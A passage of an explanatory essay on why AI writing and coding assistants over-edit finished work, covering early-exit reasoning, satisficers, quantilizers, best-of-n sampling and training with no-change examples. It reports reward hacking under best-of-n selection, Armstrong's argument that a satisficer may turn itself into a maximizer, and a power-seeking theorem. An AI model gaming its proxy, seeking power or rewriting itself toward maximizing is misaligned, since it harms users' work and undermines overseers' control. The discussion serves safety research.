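*LEDGER* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on editing documents whose parts depend on one another. The model's edits were consistent 49% of the time at low reasoning effort, 43% at medium and 57% at high. With a map of the connections between parts, it reached 80% at low effort, a larger improvement than extra reasoning produced.

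The mathematics therefore supports only a modest conclusion about drafts, that giving a model more time to think doesn't guarantee that it will keep a good answer. It can't be used to work out how many tokens are too many for an abstract. Caldarella and colleagues limit their conclusions to questions with checkable answers, and nobody can count the changes from right to wrong when readers disagree about which version is right. Parts of the abstract do have checkable answers, such as whether two sample sizes agree, and more reasoning is likely to help there, as it did with GPT-5.5's references. There is little reason to expect the same benefit when the choice is between two sound sentences.

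### Stopping early or starting low

Developers have tried to limit overthinking by making models stop reasoning sooner. One *early exit* rule stops a model once its answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. Caldarella and colleagues tried this rule on their models for answering questions about images.

| Stop after the answer holds for | Average steps | Accuracy | Harmful overthinking |
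|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| 5 steps | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
| 2 steps | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

The rule removed much of the waste but increased the harm. This can happen because some models lose the right answer and later recover it, and an early exit may stop them before they recover it. Training a model to decide when to reason worked better. DualMind-VLM, trained this way, took fewer than half as many steps as VL-Rethinker, which was trained to reason at length. DualMind-VLM was almost as accurate (66.3% against 66.6%) and had a slightly lower rate of harmful overthinking (8.6% against 11.1%).

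Another option is to start at the lowest effort level and go higher only if the result fails a check. Sun and colleagues found that this did at least as well as always using the highest level, for every model and benchmark, and cost less for most of the commercial models. Models couldn't reliably choose the right level from the task description alone, so the method depends on a good check. Turning reasoning off can cost more than using low effort. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it made about four times as many calls with no reasoning and cost 4.6 times as much.

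For the grant abstract, a low-effort pass could check the word limit and the figures. A problem with either would justify a closer look, but if both are fine, the method gives no reason to raise the effort. A failed check is a better reason to continue than having budget left, but there is no such check for whether a sound sentence could be a little more graceful.

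## Satisficers, quantilizers and other limits on optimization

A reasoning budget limits how long a model searches, but a model with a small budget can still pick the highest-scoring option it finds. AI safety researchers have proposed agents that limit how hard they optimize. They mostly had far more powerful systems in mind than today's writing assistants, but the same mathematics applies when an assistant chooses among versions of a grant abstract.

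### When a proxy stops tracking quality

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. Suppose an assistant scores versions of the abstract by how convincing a model judge finds them. Among ordinary drafts, the more convincing ones may well be better, but the most convincing of ten thousand versions may claim results that the study doesn't support. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* calls this "extremal Goodhart", in which optimizing a proxy aggressively leads outside the range where it is useful.

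The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave one reason this happens. If a score depends on only some of the things people care about, a system that maximizes it will often push the rest to extreme values. A judge that rewards clarity and confidence but can't check accuracy gives the assistant no reason to protect accuracy, and overclaiming is an easy way to sound confident.

This is worse than the optimizer's curse, where the judge's errors were random and picking from more edits still improved the abstract, though by less than the judge estimated. When the errors are largest among the top-scoring versions, a wider search can make the abstract worse.

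*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) research agenda by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, proposed studying *mild optimization*. A mild optimizer pursues its goal "without trying too hard" and stops once it has achieved the goal pretty well. Setting a modest goal doesn't guarantee this behavior, because a maximizer told to make only 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it has to make sure that it really made 1,000. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that is asked to paint one car pink, paints it and stops.

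Some software is already designed to optimize less than it could. For example, developers limit how far ahead a computer chess opponent looks, because people enjoy a challenge more than certain defeat. Taylor and colleagues point out that many AI systems are mild optimizers only because they lack the resources to optimize harder, a limit that won't hold as they improve.

Mild optimization differs from low impact, which means having few side effects. An agent can pursue low impact as hard as any other goal. If its task is to build a house with as little effect on the world as possible, it might prevent the owner from moving in. Similarly, an assistant that changes as few characters as possible could resolve a conflict between "400 patients" and "40 patients" by deleting a zero, which may leave the wrong number in both places. Arbital recommends combining the two, so that an agent keeps its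 impact fairly low without searching for strange ways to reduce it further.

### Why a satisficer may become a maximizer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested limiting optimization by building agents that satisfice, in Simon's sense, but he acknowledged that such an agent might still choose an extreme plan. If it must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible. The agent would accept that plan because it meets the standard.

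Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to modify itself has an even simpler route to an extreme plan. His satisficer accepts any plan whose *expected utility*, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, reaches a target. The argument has three steps:

1. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
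2. Putting a maximizer in charge therefore gives an expected utility at least as high as leaving the satisficer in charge.
3. So if the satisficer has any plan that reaches its target, turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry on will reach the target too, and this may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

A reader's example shows that becoming a maximizer can even be necessary. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would hold out for 10 and expect 9. (Another reader noted that she could simply plan her whole strategy in advance, but in this game that strategy is the same as a maximizer's.)

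The argument shows only that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, not that it would prefer to. If it expects to reach its target anyway, it has no particular reason to change. But an agent that is indifferent between satisficing and maximizing isn't reliably safe. Arbital calls satisficing consistent but not stable, because a satisficer approves of other ways of thinking as well as its own.

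Other readers proposed a bounded utility, which counts 10 paperclips as worth no more than 9, so that the agent gains nothing from becoming a maximizer. The agent would also reject some absurd gambles. A 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of getting 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips yields 10 on average, so Armstrong's satisficer could accept it, but the cap makes the gamble worth almost nothing. Armstrong replied that an agent with bounded utility is already a maximizer. It has no use for extra paperclips, but it can always try to be more certain of getting the ones it needs, so it will prefer a plan with a 99.99% chance of success to one with 99.9%.

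A third reply is to subtract a penalty for the resources used, including those spent searching. Checking the paperclips again eventually uses resources worth more than the extra certainty, as in Schmidtz's stopping rule. This removes much of the pressure towards extremes, provided that the penalty covers every resource used. An assistant that counts its own computing time but not the researcher's reading time will still edit too much. An extreme plan can also take little effort from the agent itself. Arbital compares this to a lazy person who builds a powerful AI because that is easier than doing the work.

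Today's writing assistants can easily add a maximizing step, even though they don't rewrite their own code in the middle of a task. An assistant that needs only a good enough abstract could write fifty versions and return the one its judge scores highest. That version meets the standard, so satisficing doesn't rule it out.

### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* as a more stable form of mild optimization. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, it picks a random action from the top few percent of a distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a formal definition.

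Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted *base distribution*, and let *U*(*a*) be the action's proxy score. Rank the actions by *U* and work down from the top until their base probabilities add up to *q*. The quantilizer picks each action above this cut-off with probability

*Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*) / *q*

and never picks an action below it. If an action straddles the cut-off, it gets whatever probability is left. With *q* = 1, the quantilizer just imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, restricted to actions that the base distribution includes.

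No action is ever more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Now let *C*(*a*) be some harm that the proxy misses, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* by *C*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

E<sub>*Q*</sub>[*C*] = Σ *Q*(*a*) *C*(*a*) ≤ Σ *D*(*a*) *C*(*a*) / *q* = E<sub>*D*</sub>[*C*] / *q*

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. To use *q* = 0.1, developers only need to know that ordinary behaviour is safe enough on average for 10 times its harm to be tolerable. They don't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

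Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy of this type. If an agent picks some action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does, it breaks the bound when all the harm comes from that action. An agent that keeps the bound for every possible pattern of harm must therefore keep each action's probability within 1/*q* times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score under that limit because it gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

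Developers already have another way to keep a model close to a trusted starting point, which a reader's comment on *Explained Simply*, a forum introduction to quantilizers, points out. Training on human preferences usually includes a penalty for the *KL divergence* between the new model and the old one. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's choices. The average can be small even if one dangerous action has become far more likely. Suppose a bizarre rewrite has a base probability of 0.1%. A model that raises this to 5% and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only 0.15. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a much larger divergence, 2.3, but it can't raise the probability of the bizarre rewrite above 1%.

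### Picking the best of *n*

An assistant can't list every possible reply with its probability, but it can approximate a quantilizer by sampling. For *q* = 0.1, it could write 100 versions of a reply and return one of the ten highest-scoring at random. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, describes sampling from a suitably conditioned model as a natural way to build a quantilizer, though he doubts that this adds much safety.

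*Best-of-n sampling* is simpler and already common. The model writes *n* replies, and the software returns the one with the highest proxy score. If harm is never negative, the harm from the chosen reply can't exceed the total harm from all *n* replies, which averages *n* × E<sub>*D*</sub>[*C*]. So the same bound holds for best-of-*n* as for a quantilizer, with *n* in place of 1/*q*. For example, the best of ten replies does, on average, at most ten times the harm of a single reply.

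### A quantilizer edits the abstract

Suppose the researcher's abstract is finished, and a trusted editor would leave it alone 60% of the time, make a light edit 30% of the time, rewrite it 9.9% of the time and produce a bizarre rewrite 0.1% of the time. The proxy gives higher scores to more visible changes, so it ranks the bizarre rewrite first and no change last. The true harm is 0 points for no change, 1 for a light edit, 3 for a rewrite and 100 for a bizarre rewrite.

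| Way of choosing | No change | Light edit | Rewrite | Bizarre rewrite | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 60% | 30% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 1.39 |
| Best of 2 | 36% | 45% | 18.8% | 0.2% | 1.21 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% | 3.97 |
| Best of 10 | 0.6% | 34.3% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 3.26 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 |

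The maximizer always picks the bizarre rewrite. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks it 1% of the time and does about a twenty-fifth as much harm as the maximizer, but it never leaves the finished abstract alone. With *q* = 0.5, the quantilizer leaves it alone 20% of the time, a third as often as the trusted editor.

These figures follow from the ranking. "No change" occupies the bottom 60% of the base distribution, so the quantilizer can select it only if *q* is above 0.4, and then does so with probability (*q* − 0.4)/*q*, which is below 60% for every *q* less than 1. With a proxy that rewards visible change, quantilizing therefore limits the damage from over-editing but always makes no-change answers rarer than in the base distribution.

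One way to make a quantilizer more restrained is to improve its proxy. If the proxy subtracted the researcher's reading time, leaving this abstract alone could rank first, and any quantilizer with *q* of 0.6 or less would then leave it alone every time. But the proxy must still rank a repair above no change when the abstract has a real fault.

The other is to use a more restrained base distribution. Suppose the trusted editor leaves finished work alone 95% of the time, makes a light edit 4.9% of the time and rewrites it 0.1% of the time. Even with the bad proxy and *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer now leaves the abstract alone half the time. This result depends heavily on the choice of editor. The models in Marmonier and colleagues' translation study left far fewer passages alone than human editors did, so a quantilizer based on a model like those would have very little restraint to preserve.

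### Best-of-*n* sampling and reward hacking

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe a common pattern in best-of-*n*. As *n* grows, the true quality of the chosen reply rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the measure.

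This pattern appears if the abstract now contains a fault that is worth 6 points to fix. A light edit fixes it for a net gain of 5, and a rewrite fixes it for a net gain of 3. A bizarre rewrite fixes nothing and loses 100. The base probabilities and the proxy stay the same.

| Replies sampled | Average gain, faulty abstract | Average gain, finished abstract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 2.61 | −1.21 |
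| 5 | 3.28 | −2.23 |
| 10 | 2.64 | −3.26 |
| 100 | −6.81 | −12.24 |

For the faulty abstract, a little selection helps because it makes an edit more likely than no change. Five replies is the best number, and beyond that the growing chance of a bizarre rewrite outweighs the benefit. For the finished abstract, any selection makes the result worse.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that under fairly broad conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction once. Their method, HedgeTune, looks for the best *n*, which is easier to find when there is only one turning point. But it needs some examples with both true and proxy scores, and these are hard to get for prose. The best *n* also depends on the work, as the two abstracts show, so a developer who tuned *n* on drafts with faults would choose a number too high for finished ones.

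Researchers disagree about whether best-of-*n* is a good method. Earlier theoretical work, including *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), judged methods by their average true reward and found that best-of-*n* falls short of a more complicated method that penalizes unlikely replies. In response, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use *win rate*, meaning how often people or a strong model would prefer the chosen reply to an ordinary one, because developers usually have comparisons and not true scores. By that measure, best-of-*n* is optimal if *n* is well chosen.

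A large *n* still leads to reward hacking in their analysis, so they also propose a variant that penalizes replies the original model was very unlikely to write. They prove that its performance doesn't decline as *n* grows, so developers wouldn't have to find the right *n*. But win rate counts every loss equally, so a reply that ruins a finished abstract counts as no worse than one that adds a clumsy phrase. If judges favor visible changes, as the proxy in the example does, an unchanged abstract will also lose most of its comparisons.

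### Does quantilizing help in practice?

Carey worked out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. He splits true performance into the proxy score *U* and a hidden part *I*, and assumes that the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most *k*. If the proxy can overstate performance but never understate it, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, which is

E<sub>*Q*</sub>[*U*] − *k*/*q*

Suppose the proxy gives the four ways of treating the abstract 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, with the bizarre rewrite highest. If *k* is 0.1, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 guarantees an average of at least 1.01 points and one with *q* = 0.5 guarantees 0.80. If *k* is 0.2, the guarantees fall to 0.01 and 0.60, so the milder quantilizer has the higher guarantee. Choosing *q* therefore requires some idea of how much hidden harm ordinary editing does.

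When the hidden loss is limited, either maximizing the proxy or imitating the base distribution gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. A researcher who keeps the original and checks every version sets such a limit, because the most they can lose is their time. Quantilizing is more useful when nobody checks. If hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee, because large hidden benefits in ordinary behaviour may offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and drop the benefits.

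Carey then tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a misleading proxy. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded moving to the right, so the maximizer parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the robot fell over. In the third, a pinball player had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the proxy counted only the points.

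The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. In the hopping game, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than simple imitation of the human players, but those with larger values of *q* were hardly better than imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only the pinball game met the conditions for Carey's guarantee, so the theory didn't predict where quantilizing would help most. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the ideal version.

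Repetition causes a more serious problem. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the assistant revises the abstract ten times, and the researcher's voice disappears completely only if all ten revisions are rewrites. The trusted editor makes rewrites 10% of the time, including bizarre ones, so the voice would disappear by chance in one of every ten billion sequences. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 rewrites every time, so the voice is certain to disappear. Each round stays within its limit of 10, but over ten rounds the limits multiply to 10<sup>10</sup>. Applying *q* = 0.1 once, to whole sequences of revisions, would keep the probability to at most one in a billion. Kosoy extends quantilizing to decisions with many steps, and shows that computing the result isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

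Another objection is that a quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer that can output only a few bits of information. If plans are drawn at random from the base distribution and numbered, about one in every 1/*q* is in the top *q*, so a maximizer needs only about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits to give the number of such a plan. That is roughly 3 bits for *q* = 0.1 and 10 bits for *q* = 0.001. If the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, a quantilizer can also roughly match a maximizer limited to short outputs. Someone who doubts that short outputs make a powerful AI safe could therefore doubt quantilizers for the same reason.

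But the equivalence concerns how well the two agents achieve their goal, not how much harm they do. The maximizer can pick the same harmful short plan every time, whereas a quantilizer with a trustworthy base distribution rarely picks it. The objection is a good reason to avoid a base distribution that merely favours short plans.

### Self-modification and the search for power

Armstrong's argument has less force against quantilizers. Becoming a maximizer is often a good way to satisfice, but it usually isn't a way to quantilize, because a maximizer picks its favourite plan while a quantilizer picks at random among many. If people in the agent's position would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. This protection depends entirely on the base distribution, and the risk adds up over many decisions. Arbital calls quantilizing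 only incremental progress towards stable mild optimization. It adds that if good long-term outcomes are very unlikely to begin with, a quantilizer may not achieve them.

The base distribution matters as much in a result about power-seeking, which here means keeping many options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. For any set of preferences that ranks death first, swapping the value of death with that of the cherry or the apple gives two new sets under which he goes right. So among all the rearrangements, those that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by at least two to one.

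The result requires only an agent whose choices change when someone rearranges its goals in this way, not a perfect maximizer. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner's forum post about the paper, gives as examples satisficers, agents that pick the best of a few random plans, and quantilizers whose base distribution treats all plans as equally likely, but not quantilizers that imitate people. "Most" here means most rearrangements of a goal, and developers don't pick goals at random. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that several theorems of this kind don't establish the conclusions about dangerous AI that people have drawn from them.

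The same counting applies to editing. Suppose there are 1,000 possible versions of the abstract, one of which is the original. For every way of scoring them that puts the original first, 999 rearrangements of the scores put an edited version first. A quantilizer that treats all the versions as equally likely and uses *q* = 0.1 returns the original at most 1% of the time, whatever proxy it uses to score them. Developers who want an assistant to leave good work alone therefore have to treat "no change" as a special case.

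### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has worked on agents that have nothing to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), which he co-wrote, describes an agent whose goal is a range of acceptable results on several measures. For example, a shopper might want exactly 10 pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than 1 euro each. The agent never combines the measures into a single score, and it doesn't treat more fruit as better.

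The agent first works out which average results it can achieve from each situation. At each step it chooses actions, and a new acceptable range for what follows each one, that keep the overall average within the original range. With a single measure, it picks one action freely. If that action would take the average too high or too low, the agent chooses randomly between it and another action that would move the average the other way, with probabilities that keep the average within the range.

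Many actions usually satisfy the goal, so the agent can choose among them on grounds of safety. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that resemble a trusted default, or that avoid situations in which a failure could make events very unpredictable. They advise against maximizing even these safety measures, and recommend choosing partly at random while favouring safer actions.

For the grant abstract, the acceptable range could include any version that has at most 200 words, covers all three elements the funder requires, and contains no factual contradictions. A finished abstract is already in that range, and nothing rewards the agent for going further. But many rewrites are in the range too, so the goal alone permits a needless edit, just as Bradley found that satisficing permits a worse outcome for no reason. The agent would therefore need to leave the text alone by default. Keeping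 only the average within range is also risky, because an agent could change no sentences half the time and six the other half, and still average three. Dima and colleagues therefore also suggest preferring actions that make the results vary less.

Their tests measured how much computation the method needs, not how safe it is. In randomly generated decision problems, the number of rounds needed to set up the agent grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures, so the method may remain practical for goals with many parts. They describe their first experiments with reinforcement learning, which used a single measure, as preliminary. The method also assumes a complete model of what each action leads to, and no assistant has such a model of how a grant panel will react to a sentence.

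## Training an assistant to leave good work alone

An assistant has to learn to recognize finished work from examples, because none of these designs gives it that ability. Ordinary training may include very few examples where the right response is to change nothing.

### Why training may favour action

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that coding agents edit working code because most of the tasks they practised on in reinforcement learning needed a change. ETH SRI gives the same explanation and expects it to apply beyond code. This is still a conjecture, because these researchers tested only finished models. Testing it would require training the same model with and without tasks that need no change. The explanation can't be that models simply learn to edit every time, because GPT-5.4 mini left most of the resolved programs in FixedBench alone.

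Some published training methods use only work that needs a change. *ScRPO* (2025) teaches a model to correct itself by collecting its wrong answers and showing them to the model again, with a message that it "failed to generate the correct answer". At this stage, the model never sees a right answer that it should keep.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger example from the chip company NVIDIA, in which one group of people wrote feedback on AI replies and another group edited the replies to address it. The researchers left out replies that most reviewers found perfectly helpful, because editing couldn't meaningfully improve them. Those replies could have taught a model to leave good work unchanged. Early in the project, the human editors also often over-edited, ignoring the feedback and changing whatever they thought needed changing. NVIDIA used these edits, and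 an equal number of replies returned unchanged, as examples of bad editing.

But training on edits can also make a model edit too little. A model trained on the human edits often returned the original reply unchanged, even though the reply needed work. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the editors had kept most of the original words, so the model could predict most of the edited text by copying.

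Preference comparisons may add to the problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that raters usually see two AI replies and can't reject both. If both replies to "please improve this" are rewrites, the rater's choice shows which rewrite is better, but not whether either is better than the draft. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest comparing an AI-written paragraph with an edited version of it and treating the edited version as the better one. That makes sense for paragraphs full of clichés, but a model that saw only such pairs could learn that the edited version is always better. None of these papers measured how much such practices contribute to over-editing.

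### When editing pays

A simple calculation shows the incentive. Suppose an assistant scores 1 for fixing a fault or for correctly leaving sound work alone, and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the chance that the work is faulty, given what the assistant can see, and let *s* be the chance that it succeeds when it tries to fix a real fault. Editing scores *p* × *s* on average, and leaving the work alone scores 1 − *p*. Editing therefore pays when

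*p* > 1 / (1 + *s*)

If *s* is 0.7, the threshold is 0.59, so the assistant should edit only if it is at least 59% sure that something is wrong. If *s* is 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.83, so an assistant that is worse at fixing faults should edit less often.

If the work in every training task has a fault, leaving it alone always scores 0, while editing it scores *s* on average. The model therefore does best by editing every time. Checking for a fault first doesn't improve its score, so it never learns the threshold.

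Adding a few sound tasks may not be enough. Suppose the model can try to reproduce a reported bug, and this check detects 90% of real bugs but raises a false alarm for 10% of sound programs. If half the training tasks are faulty, a program that passes the check has only a 10% chance of being faulty, so the model should leave it alone. If 95% of the tasks are faulty, a program that passes still has a 68% chance of being faulty, and with *s* at 0.7 the model should edit it anyway. In this example, checking is useful only if fewer than about 93% of the tasks are faulty. This might be one reason Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes acknowledged that a bug was gone and still changed the code, but that is speculation.

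Developers can also move the threshold by changing the scores. If a successful fix scores 3 and a correct no-change answer scores 1, editing has the higher expected score when *p* exceeds 1 / (1 + 3*s*), which is 0.32 at *s* = 0.7. These scores would suit a grant abstract, where a missed fix can be worse than an unnecessary edit.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies a related idea to models that answer questions. The model can stop partway through its reasoning and refuse or pass the question on, for a fixed reward that developers adjust to control how often it stops. A fixed reward would be a mistake for editing, because the model would earn as much for missing a fault as for recognizing sound work. If that reward were 0.8 and *s* were 0.7, the model would do best by never editing anything.

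### Training on sentences that are already correct

Research on grammar correction provides direct evidence that no-change examples, in which the right answer is to leave the text as it is, matter in training. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, trained Google's Gemma 2 model on three mixtures of sentences, mostly written by language learners. The first contained only sentences with errors. The second was the original mixture, in which about a third of the sentences were already correct. For the third, they added the corrected version of each faulty sentence as a new no-change example.

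The table shows results per 100 errors in the test sentences. The number of wrong edits is calculated from the precision and recall that the paper reports.

| Training sentences | Share with errors | Right fixes | Wrong edits | F<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences only | 100% | 58.8 | 38.0 | 60.3 |
| Original mixture | 65–69% | 57.1 | 25.7 | 66.2 |
| Original mixture plus corrected sentences | about 40% | 53.4 | 21.4 | 66.9 |

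Leaving correct sentences out of the training data produced about 12 more wrong edits and fewer than two more correct ones. So in this task, a shortage of no-change examples causes over-correction. Researchers used to leave these sentences out deliberately because older models corrected too little.

Staruch and colleagues also tried training a model in two stages, first on faulty sentences and then on correct ones. The second stage trains the model only to leave text alone. The learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, determines how strong this stage's effect is.

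| Learning rate in the second stage | Right fixes | Wrong edits | F<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 64.2 |
| 0.0000002 | 56.1 | 24.8 | 66.2 |
| 0.0000003 | 48.7 | 17.4 | 66.8 |
| 0.0000004 | 40.2 | 11.7 | 65.3 |
| 0.0000005 | 24.8 | 6.3 | 55.3 |

The first increase avoids about five wrong edits but loses two correct fixes. The last also avoids about five wrong edits but loses 15 correct fixes. By then the model is so passive that it misses three quarters of the errors. Others would have to find the best rate again for each model and set of texts, which makes the method harder to reuse.

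### Rewarding small repairs

Zhu and colleagues made the size of a code repair part of the reward. They inserted one to ten faults into each of 4,141 programs and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to repair them. A repair that failed its tests scored −0.2. A repair that passed scored 0.1 − *e*, where *e* is the excess edit distance, a measure of how much more the repair changed than the minimal repair would have. A passing repair therefore scored 0.1 if it was as small as the minimal one, and less than a failing repair if *e* was above 0.3.

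If a repair passes with probability *s*, its average score is *s* × (0.3 − *e*) − 0.2. A repair that works only half the time but has no excess therefore gets the same average score as one that always works but has an excess of 0.15. Many users would prefer the one that always works, so the reward could in principle make a model less reliable.

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training the model:

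- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model imitates the known minimal repairs.
- **Rejection sampling:** the model writes eight repairs of each program, then imitates the three smallest that pass.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO):** the model learns to prefer the smallest of its passing repairs to the largest.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model writes 16 repairs, and training strengthens those that score above the average of the group.

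They tested each version on the kinds of bugs it had been trained on and on 20 other kinds. They also measured general coding ability on LiveCodeBench, where the original model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Tests passed, familiar bugs | Tests passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | Change in general coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
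| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to reverse the bugs it had practised on. Fewer than half of its repairs to new bugs passed, and its low excess was measured only on those. Reinforcement learning repaired about as many new bugs as DPO with little more than half the excess, and it was the only method that didn't reduce general coding ability. Its advantage remained with eight repairs per program instead of 16, when the model passed 76.3% of the tests with an excess of 0.030.

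The choice of reward made a large difference. These are the results of reinforcement learning on new bugs:

| Reward | Tests passed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Edit size and added complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 |
| Passing the tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 |

Rewarding only passed tests, as is usual, produced the largest repairs. Rewarding only small edits worked surprisingly well. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they built the tasks, since the correct repair was always small. Penalizing added complexity made the edits larger, perhaps because complexity is too crude a measure for very local repairs.

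Zhu and colleagues also tried *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of extra weights. A setting called the rank determines how many. At rank 1, the model passed 73.8% of the tests with an excess of 0.166. At rank 64, it passed 79.7% with an excess of 0.051, about the same as full training, and its general coding ability hardly changed. Since so few weights were enough, they conclude that making small edits is more a preference than a new coding skill.

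This preference carried over to real bugs in Java, although the training used only planted bugs in Python. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model changed an average of 35.3 tokens per repair, down from 51.9, and its excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. A 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074. The pass rates barely changed, but they started low, at 7.4% and 14.9%, so these figures come from only a small number of successful repairs.

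Every program in this training had a fault, so a model that returned a program unchanged always scored −0.2. The training taught the model to make smaller repairs, but gave it no practice in recognizing code that was already correct.

Developers could train a model to leave finished code alone by applying the known fix before the model starts, as FixedBench does, and rewarding it for making no changes. They would also need to include programs with a failed fix, or the model could learn to stop whenever it saw a recent attempt. Gloaguen and colleagues want training to reward checking as well as patching, but they leave open how to reduce needless edits without making models more passive on partly fixed code.

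### Making each edit acceptable

Prose can't be tested the way code can, so training a model to edit it requires another basis for reward. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to edit online arguments that were, for example, insulting or hard to understand. The model suggested edits that the writer could accept or reject individually.

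Three automatic checks tested whether each edit kept the sentence close to its original meaning, left it fluent, and followed a pattern of deletions and additions typical of human editors. The reward combined the share of edits that passed all three checks with a score for how appropriate the argument became after those edits. That score was zero if no edit passed.

Before training, 54.3% of the model's edits passed all three checks, and afterwards 66.9% did. When the researchers rewarded only the appropriateness of the finished argument, the share fell to 31.6%, although about 90% of the arguments then counted as appropriate. A reward for the final text alone therefore encouraged the model to rewrite it. (In a separate human evaluation, the fully trained model's edits scored slightly higher than the original model's on all four criteria, but only the gain in fluency was statistically significant.)

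The training improved the model's edits but didn't reduce their number, which stayed at about eight per argument. All the training arguments were inappropriate, so the model had no opportunity to learn that some arguments need no edits.

Small changes also added up when the researchers ran the model on its own output for 11 rounds. Each edit stayed fairly close to the sentence it changed, but the whole argument's similarity to the original fell from 0.74 after the first round to 0.50 after the last. Ziegenbein and colleagues call this a drift in meaning. Human judges still ranked the last round's version first for overall quality 82% of the time. The originals were poor, so the judges may have been right, but the person who wrote the argument might no longer agree with every sentence.

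### Keeping right answers and accepting valid objections

A model also needs to leave a correct answer alone when someone challenges it. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to decide when to change a challenged answer. The model answers a question and then, in a separate context, makes the strongest case it can against its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. It then judges whether the answer proposed in that case is correct, and answers the original question again.

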